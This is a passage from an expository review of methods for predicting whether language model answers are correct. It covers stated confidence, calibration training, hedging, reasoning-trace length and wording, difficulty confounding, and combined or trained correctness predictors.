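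The financial questions gave a similar result. When the models had only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated confidence between 90 and 100 for all 123 of its answers, averaging 98.5, and 83% of them were right. Fable 5 gave 97 answers with confidence in that range, averaging 94.5, and 95% of them were right. If the two models disagreed, a reader who chose the answer with higher stated confidence would usually be choosing the model that was less accurate at that level of confidence. The grader rejected some acceptable answers, so the true accuracies may be higher, but both models had the same questions and the same grader.

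Pooling answers from several models can make confidence look like a worse guide to accuracy than it is for someone who uses only one. In *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks*, Abouzahir, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a correlation between confidence and accuracy of −0.56 on Arabic questions and −0.50 on English translations. Each figure combines several older open models, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.3, so some of the negative correlation could come from weaker models reporting higher confidence.

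Converting each model's stated confidence into the accuracy observed at that level would help, but a model's usual confidence also changes with the task. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 98 on charts and 62 on the writers' ages. A change of language alone can make the conversion unreliable. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, used English requests to set a confidence cut-off above which Jev should sort short user requests correctly at least 95% of the time. Above that cut-off, Jev reached 95% accuracy in only 8 of 51 other languages and regional varieties. Typing errors could also bring its accuracy below 95%.

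### Training models to report confidence

Standard training on problems with checkable answers rewards a model for being right, regardless of the confidence it reports. Newer methods subtract a penalty based on the Brier score, which for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.04 at 20%. The average penalty is smallest when the reported confidence equals the true chance of being right.

Finlay and colleagues apply this idea twice. Their method, CALIBER, compares the confidence before reasoning with the share of the model's attempts at that question that succeed, and the confidence after reasoning with the result of the attempt itself. They tested it on maths problems with models of 7 and 30 billion parameters:

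| Training | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the output format | 0.208 | 0.644 | 0.137 | 0.609 |
| Rewards for right answers only | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| Calibrated confidence before reasoning only | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

When training rewarded only correct answers, stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. CALIBER made confidence both well calibrated and informative, but lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. In the third row, the larger model's ECE was nearly the same as with CALIBER, apparently because it reported about the same confidence for every answer.

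The gains didn't always carry over to other subjects. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, CALIBER cut the smaller model's ECE from 0.419 to 0.093 but left its AUROC at 0.58. The larger model improved on both measures, and its AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.73.

Wang and colleagues identify an obstacle to this kind of training. Before it began, the three small models they examined reported a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning can only reward or penalise responses that a model actually produces. In their simplified account, the push towards reporting a particular value is

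probability of reporting the value × (its expected reward − the average reward).

If a model reports 30% confidence in only one of 100 attempts, training pushes it only slightly towards reporting 30%, even on questions where 30% would be the right figure.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a preliminary round of training on examples spread across the whole confidence scale. The model makes 50 attempts at each question, and the target confidence for each attempt is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the attempt's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). For a question with a 40% success rate, the target is 70% for a right answer and 20% for a wrong one.

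Even without this step, one version of the penalty raised Qwen3-8B's average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82 on maths benchmarks and from 0.66 to 0.69 on general reasoning, although separation had not improved over the course of training. Running CalibSFT first raised the AUROC to 0.86 and 0.71, and cut the ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on maths and from 0.31 to 0.18 on general reasoning. CalibSFT alone improved calibration on general reasoning but reduced the AUROC to 0.61.

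These are small models that researchers trained themselves. Lee found that, among commercial models, GPT-5.6 Sol was far less overconfident about the writers' ages than GPT-4o, which came out two years earlier. GPT-4o tended to be more confident when it was wrong, while GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence had no clear relationship with correctness.

### Hedging

Users who never ask for a number may still notice when a model hedges. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested whether they should pay attention to it. Five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, answered 142 factual questions. Each question also had a version with a crucial detail missing, so a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two people judged whether each answer was right and whether its wording was hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", or a plain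 statement) or assertive ("definitely"). The published percentages imply these counts, leaving out responses that only asked for clarification or declined to answer:

| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 72 | 128 | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 579 | 390 | 40.2% |

The odds of an error were 2.6 times as high for hedged answers as for unhedged ones, and the difference remained clear after Sadi and colleagues allowed for differences between questions and models. The AUROC was only 0.56, however, because only 17% of the answers contained a hedge. In about 70% of the pairs of right and wrong answers, both were hedged or neither was, so the pair was a tie. Someone who checked every hedged answer would find 128 of the 518 errors and would also check 72 right answers.

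A hedge is therefore a reason to check an answer, but users should not put much more trust in an answer because it lacks one. A user of these models would expect an answer to be wrong 44% of the time before reading its wording, and 40% of the time after seeing that it has no hedge.

Models worded their answers much the same way when details were missing from the question. They asked for clarification or declined to answer in about a third of these cases. When they did answer, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the complete questions. They hedged 27% of these wrong answers and 22% of the wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or said what the model had assumed.

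Some features of the study may have weakened the signal. The prompt asked for concise answers, which could discourage hedging, and the middle category combined plain statements with mild hedges such as "likely". The two raters also agreed poorly on the wording at first (κ = 0.50) and had to score it again. Hedging also varied by model. Gemma 4 31B left 61% of its wrong answers unhedged, while Nemotron 3 Super left 83%.

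Models don't use hedges consistently enough for a finer scale of words to help. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied 13 models on 11 datasets. For each hedge, they averaged how often a model's other answers to the same question contradicted the hedged statement. This measures consistency, not correctness. For GPT-5, predicting the consistency of new statements from these averages gave a typical error of 0.11 on the same dataset and 0.26 on a different one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro's averages were more stable, but they hardly differed between hedges.

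The models' hedges seemed to rank in a similar order across datasets, but much of that similarity came from treating "no hedge" as a category. Without that category, the average rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. For a model like that, whether it hedges at all is more informative than whether it writes "probably" or "possibly".

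## Length and wording of the reasoning

A reasoning trace can run to thousands of words and include doubts, false starts and checks, so researchers have much more wording to count than in a concise final answer, which has little room for hedges. The trace's length may also help predict whether the answer is correct.

### Words that accompany errors

In *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of error in the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two models whose full traces they could read. The models got about 70% right on 4,428 problems from Omni-MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and 9% right on 2,088 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects.

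The 9% figure is for models from early 2025, and newer ones score far higher. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, replaced the exam in its main index with a refined 1,000-question version.

The researchers measured three things in each trace:

- **Length** is the number of words.
- **Change of sentiment** is the gap between the most positive and most negative moments, which o3-mini rated from −1 to 1. It is positive if the tone rises and negative if it falls.
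- **Wording** covers the share of sentences that contain a hedge from a fixed list, and the accuracy of traces that contain a particular word.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | Accuracy lost per extra 1,000 words | Correlation of hedging with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | DeepSeek-R1 | 72.5% | 6.2% | −0.24 |
| Omni-MATH | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.1% | 3% | −0.14 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | DeepSeek-R1 | 8.6% | No pattern | −0.10 |
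| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.2% | No pattern | −0.04 |

The strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 6% of the variation in correctness, and the weakest could be due to chance. The list of hedges includes "would", "should" and "rather", which often don't express doubt. Sentiment predicted correctness only on Omni-MATH, where accuracy was highest when the tone stayed level or became slightly more positive.

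Individual words gave a clearer signal. For each common word, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues divided the accuracy of the traces containing it by the model's overall accuracy, so a value below 1 means that traces with that word were correct less often than the model's traces overall. The table gives 95% intervals.

| Word | DeepSeek-R1, Omni-MATH | Claude, Omni-MATH | DeepSeek-R1, exam | Claude, exam |
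|---|---|---|---|---|
| complexity | 0.50 ± 0.07 | 0.71 ± 0.08 | 0.61 ± 0.29 | 0.54 ± 0.24 |
| guess | 0.42 ± 0.06 | 0.80 ± 0.05 | 0.69 ± 0.29 | 0.76 ± 0.23 |
| stuck | 0.51 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.06 | 0.71 ± 0.29 | 0.81 ± 0.32 |
| angle | 0.81 ± 0.04 | 0.84 ± 0.03 | 0.90 ± 0.25 | 0.90 ± 0.19 |

When DeepSeek-R1 wrote "guess" on an Omni-MATH problem, it was right about 30% of the time, compared with 72.5%. No word predicted a correct answer as reliably as "guess" predicted a wrong one. Only "so" had a value above 1 in all four columns, and the researchers attributed that to chance.

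Some of the words probably reflect the subject of the question. "Solve", "equation" and "therefore" appeared to predict correct answers because the models did better on the exam's mathematics questions. Judging by the published breakdown by subject, they got 9% to 10% of those right and about 5.5% of the rest. "Angle" expresses no doubt, but it appeared to predict wrong answers because both models did worse than usual on geometry.

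Trace length is probably another reason why so many words were associated with errors. Longer traces are more likely to contain any given word, and on Omni-MATH they were less accurate. The full list of words associated with errors has more than 100 entries, including "they", "thing" and "next". The finding that words predict errors better than successes may therefore come partly from checking only whether a word appears, without adjusting for trace length.

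The researchers also tried a simple rule that calls an answer wrong if its trace contains any of the five worst words. On test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the rule was correct 65% of the time on Omni-MATH and 61% on the exam. At the models' actual accuracy on Omni-MATH, answers with one of the words would be right about 55% of the time and those without about 81%. On the exam, the figures would be 6% and 14%, so the absence of these words would be no reason to trust an answer. These estimates may be somewhat high, since the researchers seem to have chosen the words using all the answers, including those in the test sets.

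They report that the rule did much better than stated confidence, which gave the correct verdict only 51% of the time, but the comparison is unfair because they converted confidence into verdicts at random. A confidence of 95%, for example, became a verdict of "right" with 95% probability. Suppose a model always reported 98% when it was right and 95% when it was wrong. Its confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but this method would give the correct verdict only 51.5% of the time on a balanced test set. The models were certainly overconfident, but this test can't show whether they were more confident when they were right.

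### Long traces and long answers

In other studies, length alone predicts correctness fairly well. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models built on Qwen2.5 on ten datasets. For one of them, OpenThinker2-32B, treating shorter traces as more likely to be right gave an average AUROC of 0.73, ranging from 0.62 to 0.81. Across the models, length predicted correctness about as well as stated confidence. Adding the two measures, after putting them on the same scale, beat either one alone in most cases, so each contained information the other lacked.

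Length was less useful where the models got most questions wrong, which fits its failure on Humanity's Last Exam.

The link between length and correctness may not come from how GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, penalizes wrong responses. GRPO divides the penalty by the response's length, which encourages long wrong responses. But when Devic and colleagues trained a small model without this division, the AUROC of length was 0.59, about the same as with ordinary GRPO.

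How well length predicts a correct answer depends heavily on the type of question. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, had eight open models answer 1,171 questions eight times each. The AUROC of length was between 0.76 and 0.97 on mathematics problems with open answers, and between 0.52 and 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. Open mathematics problems vary more in how much work they need, so differences in length can reflect larger differences in work. In all eight models, length was also a worse predictor on the other benchmarks than on MATH-500, which Althoubi used for fitting.

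In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) compared the length of right and wrong final responses from 34 models to 169 multiple-choice radiology questions. They measured length in tokens (words or parts of words).

| | Median length, right | Median length, wrong | Equivalent AUROC for longer responses |
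|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 280 tokens | 256 tokens | 0.52 |
| With a report on relevant evidence | 660 tokens | 668 tokens | 0.50 |

Without the report, correct answers were slightly longer than wrong ones, whereas correct reasoning traces are usually shorter. The difference may come from pooling models whose accuracy ranged from 37% to 88%, because the more accurate models may write more.

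The sign can change because the extra words have different causes. A reasoning model usually keeps writing until it settles on an answer, so failed approaches and repeated checks make the trace longer, and a long trace often means the model had difficulty. A final answer usually leaves out the failed approaches, and its length depends more on how much detail the model gives. A model that knows more about a topic may give more detail, and some scoring methods, such as the one in the Colombian law benchmark, reward that detail.

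Longer traces can also accompany higher scores on tasks where thoroughness helps. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 with the shortest quarter of its traces and 0.58 with the longest quarter. A model that has to find many relationships in a text may find more of them in a longer trace. The pattern was weak, though. Only two of the models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1, had a statistically significant correlation between length and score, and both correlations were below 0.2.

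### Several attempts at the same question

Hard questions tend to produce both long traces and wrong answers. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, gave Qwen3-8B 750 easy and 750 hard mathematics problems. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, and the hard ones were over-represented among long traces.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose 80% of the long traces and 20% of the short ones came from hard problems, and length made no difference among problems of the same difficulty. The short traces would still be right 75% of the time and the long ones 43%. (David stopped every trace at 512 tokens, which probably made the real contrast larger, because a model that runs out of space before it answers is counted as wrong.)

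Comparing several attempts at the same question removes this problem, because the difficulty is the same each time. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) collected 100 attempts per question from each reasoning model and 256 from each ordinary model. For each model, they dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong, then compared the lengths of its right and wrong attempts at each remaining question. The right attempts tended to be shorter for reasoning models, but there was no stable difference for ordinary models.

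The gap can be very large in small models. *ShorterBetter* (2025) describes a similar test with ten attempts at each of 150 mathematics problems. On average, wrong attempts were 5,541 tokens longer than right ones for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and 5,910 tokens longer for a 7-billion-parameter version. A few attempts that repeat the same reasoning over and over could account for much of these average differences.

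These comparisons may also resolve a disagreement about ordinary models. Devic and colleagues concluded that length becomes informative only after a model is trained to reason, but Althoubi found that length worked about equally well on MATH-500 for models with and without reasoning, with average AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.88. Althoubi attributes the difference to the format of the questions. Alternatively, ordinary models may write more on harder problems but not when a particular attempt is going badly, which would still make length informative across a whole benchmark.

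These findings don't show that making a model write less will make it more accurate. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues cut reasoning short and made the models answer at once, answer quality fell sharply. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) warn that a shorter trace may only show that the model stopped sooner. For the same reason, a rule such as "distrust traces over 5,000 words" would need to change whenever a developer changed the model's reasoning settings.

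### "Wait" and other markers

Counting the hedges in a trace can amount to measuring its length. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, Althoubi found that the number of words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.81. After he removed the part of the count that length could explain, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. This may be why Devic and colleagues had found that counting a single well-chosen word, most often "maybe", predicted correctness about as well as length did.

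Hedge density seems to carry some information of its own, at least on some tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that wrong attempts at a question had more hedges per word than right ones, and also more thinking markers per word, their term for words such as "wait" and "alternatively". *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reports a test that controlled for length, question and model. Right traces had 0.44 fewer hedges per 1,000 characters than wrong ones in one task, but in a second task the difference could have been due to chance.

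Wang, Zhu and colleagues then trained a classifier on the markers. It reached F1 scores of 0.75 for one model and 0.86 for another. But if 76% of the answers were right, labeling every answer as right would also give an F1 score of 0.86.

The meaning of a marker depends on how the model was trained. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) compared two reasoning models, R1-32B and QwQ-32B, that were probably both built on Qwen2.5-32B but trained differently afterwards. The table shows the average probability each model gave to a word at the start of a new paragraph.

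| Word | R1-32B, right | R1-32B, wrong | QwQ-32B, right | QwQ-32B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therefore | 4.1% | 1.6% | 7.6% | 3.6% |
| Alternatively | 3.7% | 9.0% | 7.8% | 17.8% |
| The | 5.0% | 3.1% | 5.5% | 8.5% |

In both R1-32B and QwQ-32B, "therefore" was associated with right answers and "alternatively" with wrong ones, but "the" was associated with right answers in one model and wrong answers in the other. "Wait" was the strongest sign of a wrong answer in R1-32B, at 26% in wrong traces and 15% in right ones, but was not among the top five for QwQ-32B. Smaller versions of R1 had nearly the same lists of words as R1-32B, so training seems to affect these associations more than model size does. These comparisons don't control for problem difficulty.

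Counting how often "wait" appears combines two uses of the word, even within one trace. Hwang and colleagues stopped the models at successive points and measured how likely they were to give the right answer. In traces that ended correctly, this probability usually rose in one sudden jump. Before the jump, "wait" tended to introduce a change of approach ("Wait, but actually…"). After it, the model was usually checking an answer it had already found ("Wait, but let me double-check…").

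A model can also learn to write "wait" often without getting much benefit from it. s1.1-32B was trained on about 1,000 examples of reasoning, compared with about 800,000 for R1-32B. It wrote "wait" about 1.5 times as often as R1-32B before the probability of the right answer jumped, but R1-32B was about four times as likely to follow the word with such a jump. Nyandwi and colleagues similarly found across 15 models that reasoning training made expressions of uncertainty three to seven times as common, although these expressions had a weak or negative relationship with correctness.

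Words that accompany errors may still help a model correct them. When Hwang and colleagues blocked the words most associated with wrong answers, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.3% for R1-32B and from 74.7% to 70.1% for QwQ-32B, but rose slightly for s1.1-32B, from 70.2% to 71.2%. Removing "wait" because it appears in wrong traces could therefore make a model less accurate and also remove a sign that its answer may be wrong.

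*SELFDOUBT* proposes comparing how much a trace hedges with how much explicit checking it contains, so that a doubt counts for less if the model goes on to check it. Like the simpler word counts, this method needs only the text of the trace, not the model's internal probabilities. It would be much less reliable on a summary of the trace, which may omit both the doubts and the checks.

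## Question difficulty, overlapping properties and combined predictors

Citing a clue, like the length of a reasoning trace, could predict correctness only because it varies with the difficulty of the question. Suppose that half of the 1,000 invented answers were to easy questions and half to hard ones:

| Questions | Right | Wrong | Right answers that cite a clue | Wrong answers that cite a clue |
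|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 450 | 50 | 369 (82%) | 41 (82%) |
| Hard | 150 | 350 | 51 (34%) | 119 (34%) |
| All | 600 | 400 | 420 (70%) | 160 (40%) |

The bottom row is the original dataset, in which citations had an AUROC of 0.65. Within each group, right and wrong answers cite clues equally often, so the AUROC is 0.5. Difficulty is a confounder here because models answer easy questions correctly more often, and those questions might also contain more obvious clues to cite.

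Citations would still help someone who doesn't know which questions are hard. Hard questions account for 79% of the answers without a citation and 29% of those with one, so checking the answers without citations would catch more errors than checking at random. But if two agents disagree about a question and only one cites a clue, the citation is no reason to prefer that agent's answer. Someone who knows a question is hard should expect an answer to be right 30% of the time, with or without a citation.

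A single AUROC for a whole dataset can hide this problem, because it combines two kinds of comparison:

AUROC = (share of pairs from the same question × AUROC for those pairs) + (share of pairs from different questions × AUROC for those pairs).

In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested five open models, including Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, on maths and science questions. They predicted correctness from a measure of certainty based on the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens, which readers of an explanation cannot see. The AUROC was 0.80 when the correct and incorrect answers being compared came from different questions, and 0.58 when they came from the same question. About 99% of the pairs came from different questions, so the overall AUROC was also 0.80.

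A signal of difficulty can still save a lot of computation. Zhou and colleagues used certainty early in the reasoning to decide how many answers a model should generate for each question before taking a vote. This cut generated text by 82% compared with always generating 256 answers, and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points.

### Separating the property from difficulty

The most direct remedy is to compare the same model's right and wrong answers to the same question. If each question has one right and one wrong answer, only the pairs in which exactly one explanation cites a clue are informative. If the explanation that cites a clue belongs to the right answer in 45 of 60 such pairs, the odds ratio is 45 ÷ 15 = 3. In the invented dataset, it would belong to the right answer in about 30 of 60 pairs, so the odds ratio would be about 1.

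A regression with fixed effects extends this to any number of answers by giving each question and each model its own constant. The mixed-effects models described earlier pull these constants towards a common average, which can leave some confounding in place. Fixed effects don't, but when each question has only a few answers, they make ordinary logistic regression exaggerate the property's coefficient, roughly doubling it with two answers per question. Conditional logistic regression avoids this exaggeration by using only comparisons within a question.

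None of these methods gets any information from questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. This excludes a third of the model-question pairs in Zhou and colleagues' data.

If each question has only one answer, researchers can add difficulty to the regression as another predictor. In the invented dataset this gives

log-odds of a right answer = 2.20 + 0 × citation − 3.04 × hard question.

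The citation's coefficient is zero because difficulty accounts for its whole relationship with correctness. But controlling for difficulty fully removes such a relationship only if difficulty is measured accurately. Suppose a rater mislabels a random 20% of the easy questions as hard and 20% of the hard ones as easy. Citations would then have an AUROC of 0.63 among the questions labelled easy and 0.59 among those labelled hard, instead of the 0.5 that accurate labels would give in both groups. A property that still predicts correctness after controlling for difficulty may therefore do so only because difficulty was measured poorly. Difficulty also varies by model, so the share of other models that got a question right is a useful but imperfect measure of it.

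In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) applied two of these remedies to the same data. A small model, Ouro-RLTT, worked on artificial logic problems, and a classifier used its internal activity over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. Adding the classifier to a baseline of token probabilities raised the AUROC by 0.15. When the baseline also included features of the question, such as the number of proof steps, the gain was 0.05, and its 95% interval just included zero.

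Difficulty explained only part of the classifier's success. In 73 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, the classifier gave the right answer the higher score 74% of the time. A simple classifier that used only the words of the prompt and the same 48 tokens did so 75% of the time, so the visible text contained a similar signal. Both mostly detected attempts that would settle early on a wrong answer. On school maths problems, the first classifier scored the right answer higher in only 53% of 253 pairs, which could be chance.

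### Overlap and interaction

Properties can also be confounded with one another. Five of the six best predictors in the quiz tournament were GPT-4o's ratings, but all five could reflect one general impression. Two nearly identical ratings can each predict correctness well alone, but the second adds almost nothing to the first. A regression that includes both may give most of the weight to one because of small chance differences in the data. A property with a small coefficient in a combined regression may therefore still predict well by itself.

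The opposite can happen too. A property that predicts nothing alone may make another much more useful. Suppose two agents are each right half the time, with these levels of stated confidence:

| | When right | When wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90 | 80 |
| Agent B | 70 | 60 |

Knowing which agent gave an answer does not, alone, help predict whether it is right, because both agents are equally accurate. Confidence alone has an AUROC of 0.75, because Agent B's right answers have lower confidence than Agent A's wrong ones. A reader who knew both the agent and the confidence could identify every right answer. Real models also differ in their usual confidence, so knowing which model gave an answer could help in the same way.

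Two properties interact when the meaning of one depends on the other. High confidence might be more informative when the explanation also rests on evidence, as in these invented figures for the share of answers that are right:

| | Low confidence | High confidence | Odds ratio for high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not grounded | 40% | 45% | 1.2 |
| Grounded | 55% | 85% | 4.6 |

A regression that simply adds the two properties must use one odds ratio for confidence in both rows. Including their product solves this:

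log-odds of a right answer = *a* + *b* × confidence + *c* × grounding + *d* × confidence × grounding.

Here e^*d* is 4.6 ÷ 1.2, or about 3.8. He and colleagues used a similar principle for explanations of images when they multiplied visual fidelity by contrastiveness, since the product is high only if both scores are high.

TRACT, a method from *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026), combines 11 features of ten reasoning traces per question, such as whether hedging increases and whether the traces end up using the same words. Its formula includes an interaction between some of these features and step length. For example, frequent questions in a trace may indicate confusion if the trace is terse but careful exposition if it is wordy. TRACT therefore gives this feature and several others little weight when the average step is close to 28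 words long.

The overlap between features varies by task. On MATH-500, the features that compare vocabulary across traces reached an AUROC of 0.80 alone, and adding structural features, such as changes in step length, did not improve it. On difficult science questions and a test of causal reasoning, those two groups were the best pair. TRACT gives each question a single score based on all ten traces, so the score cannot be used to choose between two answers to the same question.

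### Measuring what a property adds

The incremental value of a property is the improvement it brings when other predictors are already in use. One way to measure it is McFadden's pseudo-R², which is based on how probable a regression makes the labels that researchers actually observed. The logarithm of that probability is the log-likelihood, and

pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the regression ÷ log-likelihood using only the base rate).

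The pseudo-R² is 0 if the predictors do no better than the base rate and approaches 1 as the predictions become certain and correct. In the invented dataset, the log-likelihood is −673 with only the base rate and −628 with citations added, so the pseudo-R² for citations is 1 − 628 ÷ 673, or about 0.07.

| Predictors | AUROC | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Difficulty | 0.81 | 0.30 |
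| Both | 0.81 | 0.30 |

Adding citations raises pseudo-R² by 0.07 over a model that uses only the base rate, but by nothing over a model that already includes question difficulty. Pseudo-R² values tend to be much lower than R² values in linear regression, and a pseudo-R² of 0.2 counts as a very good fit.

Zollicoffer and colleagues combined TRACT with each of seven other detectors and compared the best combination with TRACT alone. For Amazon's Nova Pro, the average AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.79. This gain shows that the other detector adds something to TRACT. It doesn't support the paper's claim that TRACT adds something to existing detectors, because the other detector might have reached 0.79 alone.

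Mistakes in combining predictors can also weaken a baseline. In earlier versions of his study, Kirin compressed 24,576 numbers describing the model's internal activity together with a few simpler features. This left the simpler features with almost no weight in the "combined" predictor.

### Seven self-ratings

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other self-ratings predict a model's correctness better than its stated confidence does. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash, worked on 38 tasks in eight areas, from coding to understanding people. The tasks formed a standard set and a hard set, which included questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

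With each answer, the model gave seven ratings from 1 to 10. Four were about competence: the effort it had spent, how well it had understood the task, its ability to solve it, and its confidence that the answer was right. The other three covered how pleasant the task was, how much it helped the model's goals, and how it affected the model's self-esteem. Bhattacharyya and colleagues treat all seven as possible predictors and do not claim that models experience effort or self-esteem.

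On average, the best single rating had an AUROC 7 to 10 percentage points higher than confidence. This somewhat overstates the advantage, because the researchers picked the best of seven ratings using the same data they used for the comparison. Effort and ability were most often the best ratings, with low effort indicating a correct answer. Ties made confidence a weaker predictor, since 37% of confidence ratings were 10 out of 10, while only 6% of effort ratings were at the easy end of their scale.

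Confidence did better in some conditions. For GPT-5.2 mini and Claude, it was the rating that most often ranked first within individual areas. On a smaller set of tasks, asking GPT-5.2 mini to solve the problem in steps and give its confidence in each step brought the AUROC of its confidence to 0.88, close to the 0.89 for ability. Effort did better than confidence on tasks that depend on following a procedure (0.77 against 0.68) but worse on factual recall (0.68 against 0.83). When similar tasks were grouped into 17 overlapping categories, effort's average AUROC was only slightly higher than confidence's (0.68 against 0.66).

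Bhattacharyya and colleagues then combined all seven ratings in several ways. The table shows the average change in AUROC compared with a regression on confidence alone, for three commercial models and nine open ones.

| Method | Commercial, standard | Open, standard | Commercial, hard | Open, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.121 | −0.068 | −0.110 | −0.100 |
| Random forest | +0.033 | +0.092 | +0.082 | +0.147 |
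| Gradient boosting | +0.053 | +0.107 | +0.107 | +0.169 |

The plain average did worse than confidence because it weighted pleasantness and self-esteem, which predicted little, as heavily as effort and ability. Gradient boosting builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It can learn how much weight to give each rating and how the ratings interact, but it must be trained on answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. The researchers tested it on answers it had not trained on, but these apparently came from the same tasks, so some of the gain may come from learning which patterns of ratings belong to which task.

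The ratings also overlapped. For most of the models, two underlying factors explained the differences among all seven ratings and roughly matched the division between competence and the other three. For several of the smaller open models, one factor was enough. Even so, adding effort to confidence raised the pseudo-R² by up to 0.11 on the standard tasks and 0.14 on the hard ones.

Most of the predictive value that self-rated effort added seems to have come from question difficulty. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the 12 models, rate how hard each question would be for a language model and for a college graduate. They then measured how much each self-rating improved prediction beyond these difficulty ratings and, separately, beyond prompt and response length.

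| Added to | Tasks | Effort | Ability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths | Standard | 0.088 | 0.061 | 0.058 |
| Lengths | Hard | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.067 |
| Difficulty ratings | Standard | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Difficulty ratings | Hard | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.010 |

The figures are increases in pseudo-R², averaged over the 12 models. When the baseline included difficulty, effort added less than a tenth of what it had added to the length baseline, and slightly less than confidence added. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that the competence ratings largely keep their predictive value. That is fair if it refers to statistical significance on the standard tasks, but the remaining contribution is tiny. Some of it may reflect difficulty that Claude Opus 4.7 failed to measure.

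Other results fit the same explanation. The models agreed closely on which tasks took more effort, and all four competence ratings worked better in areas where accuracy varied more between tasks. But larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, so the ratings also depended on the model.

A rating that mainly tracks difficulty can still help a model decide when not to answer. Claude was right 28% of the time when it had to answer every hard question. When it could decline after considering its confidence, 35% of the answers it gave were right, and this rose to 42% when it also considered effort and ability. Gemini improved only from 52.4% to 53.2%.

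### Predictors trained on whole responses

Researchers can also train a language model on whole responses marked right or wrong, instead of choosing properties to measure. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way in *Generalized Correctness Models*, using eight models' responses to MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions. The predictor takes the question, the response and the name of the model that wrote the response, and outputs a probability that the answer is right.

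The table compares its AUROC with that of predictors trained only on the model or dataset in question.

| Tested on | General predictor | Specialised predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B, one of the eight models | 0.865 | 0.811 |
| Phi-3-mini, a new model | 0.876 | 0.853 |
| Qwen3-32B, a new model | 0.877 | 0.876 |
| TriviaQA, a new dataset | 0.896 | 0.895 |

The general predictor ranked answers at least as well as the specialised ones, even for models and questions it had not trained on. Its probabilities were less well calibrated on the new dataset, TriviaQA, where its expected calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the specialised predictor. Adjusting the probabilities with 5% of the new data reduced the error to 0.031. TriviaQA also tests factual knowledge, so these results don't show that the predictor would work on very different tasks.

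Xiao and colleagues trained versions of the predictor with less information to find out what it relied on. Accuracy fell when they removed everything in the response except the chosen option, and fell again when they removed the option too. They attribute the first drop to the phrasing of the response, but the removed text also included reasoning, sometimes more than 1,000 tokens on maths questions, so the predictor could have been checking the steps. The second drop suggests that the predictor uses its own knowledge of the right answer, as a model grader might. Removing the model's name from the version that kept only the chosen option from the response lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%.

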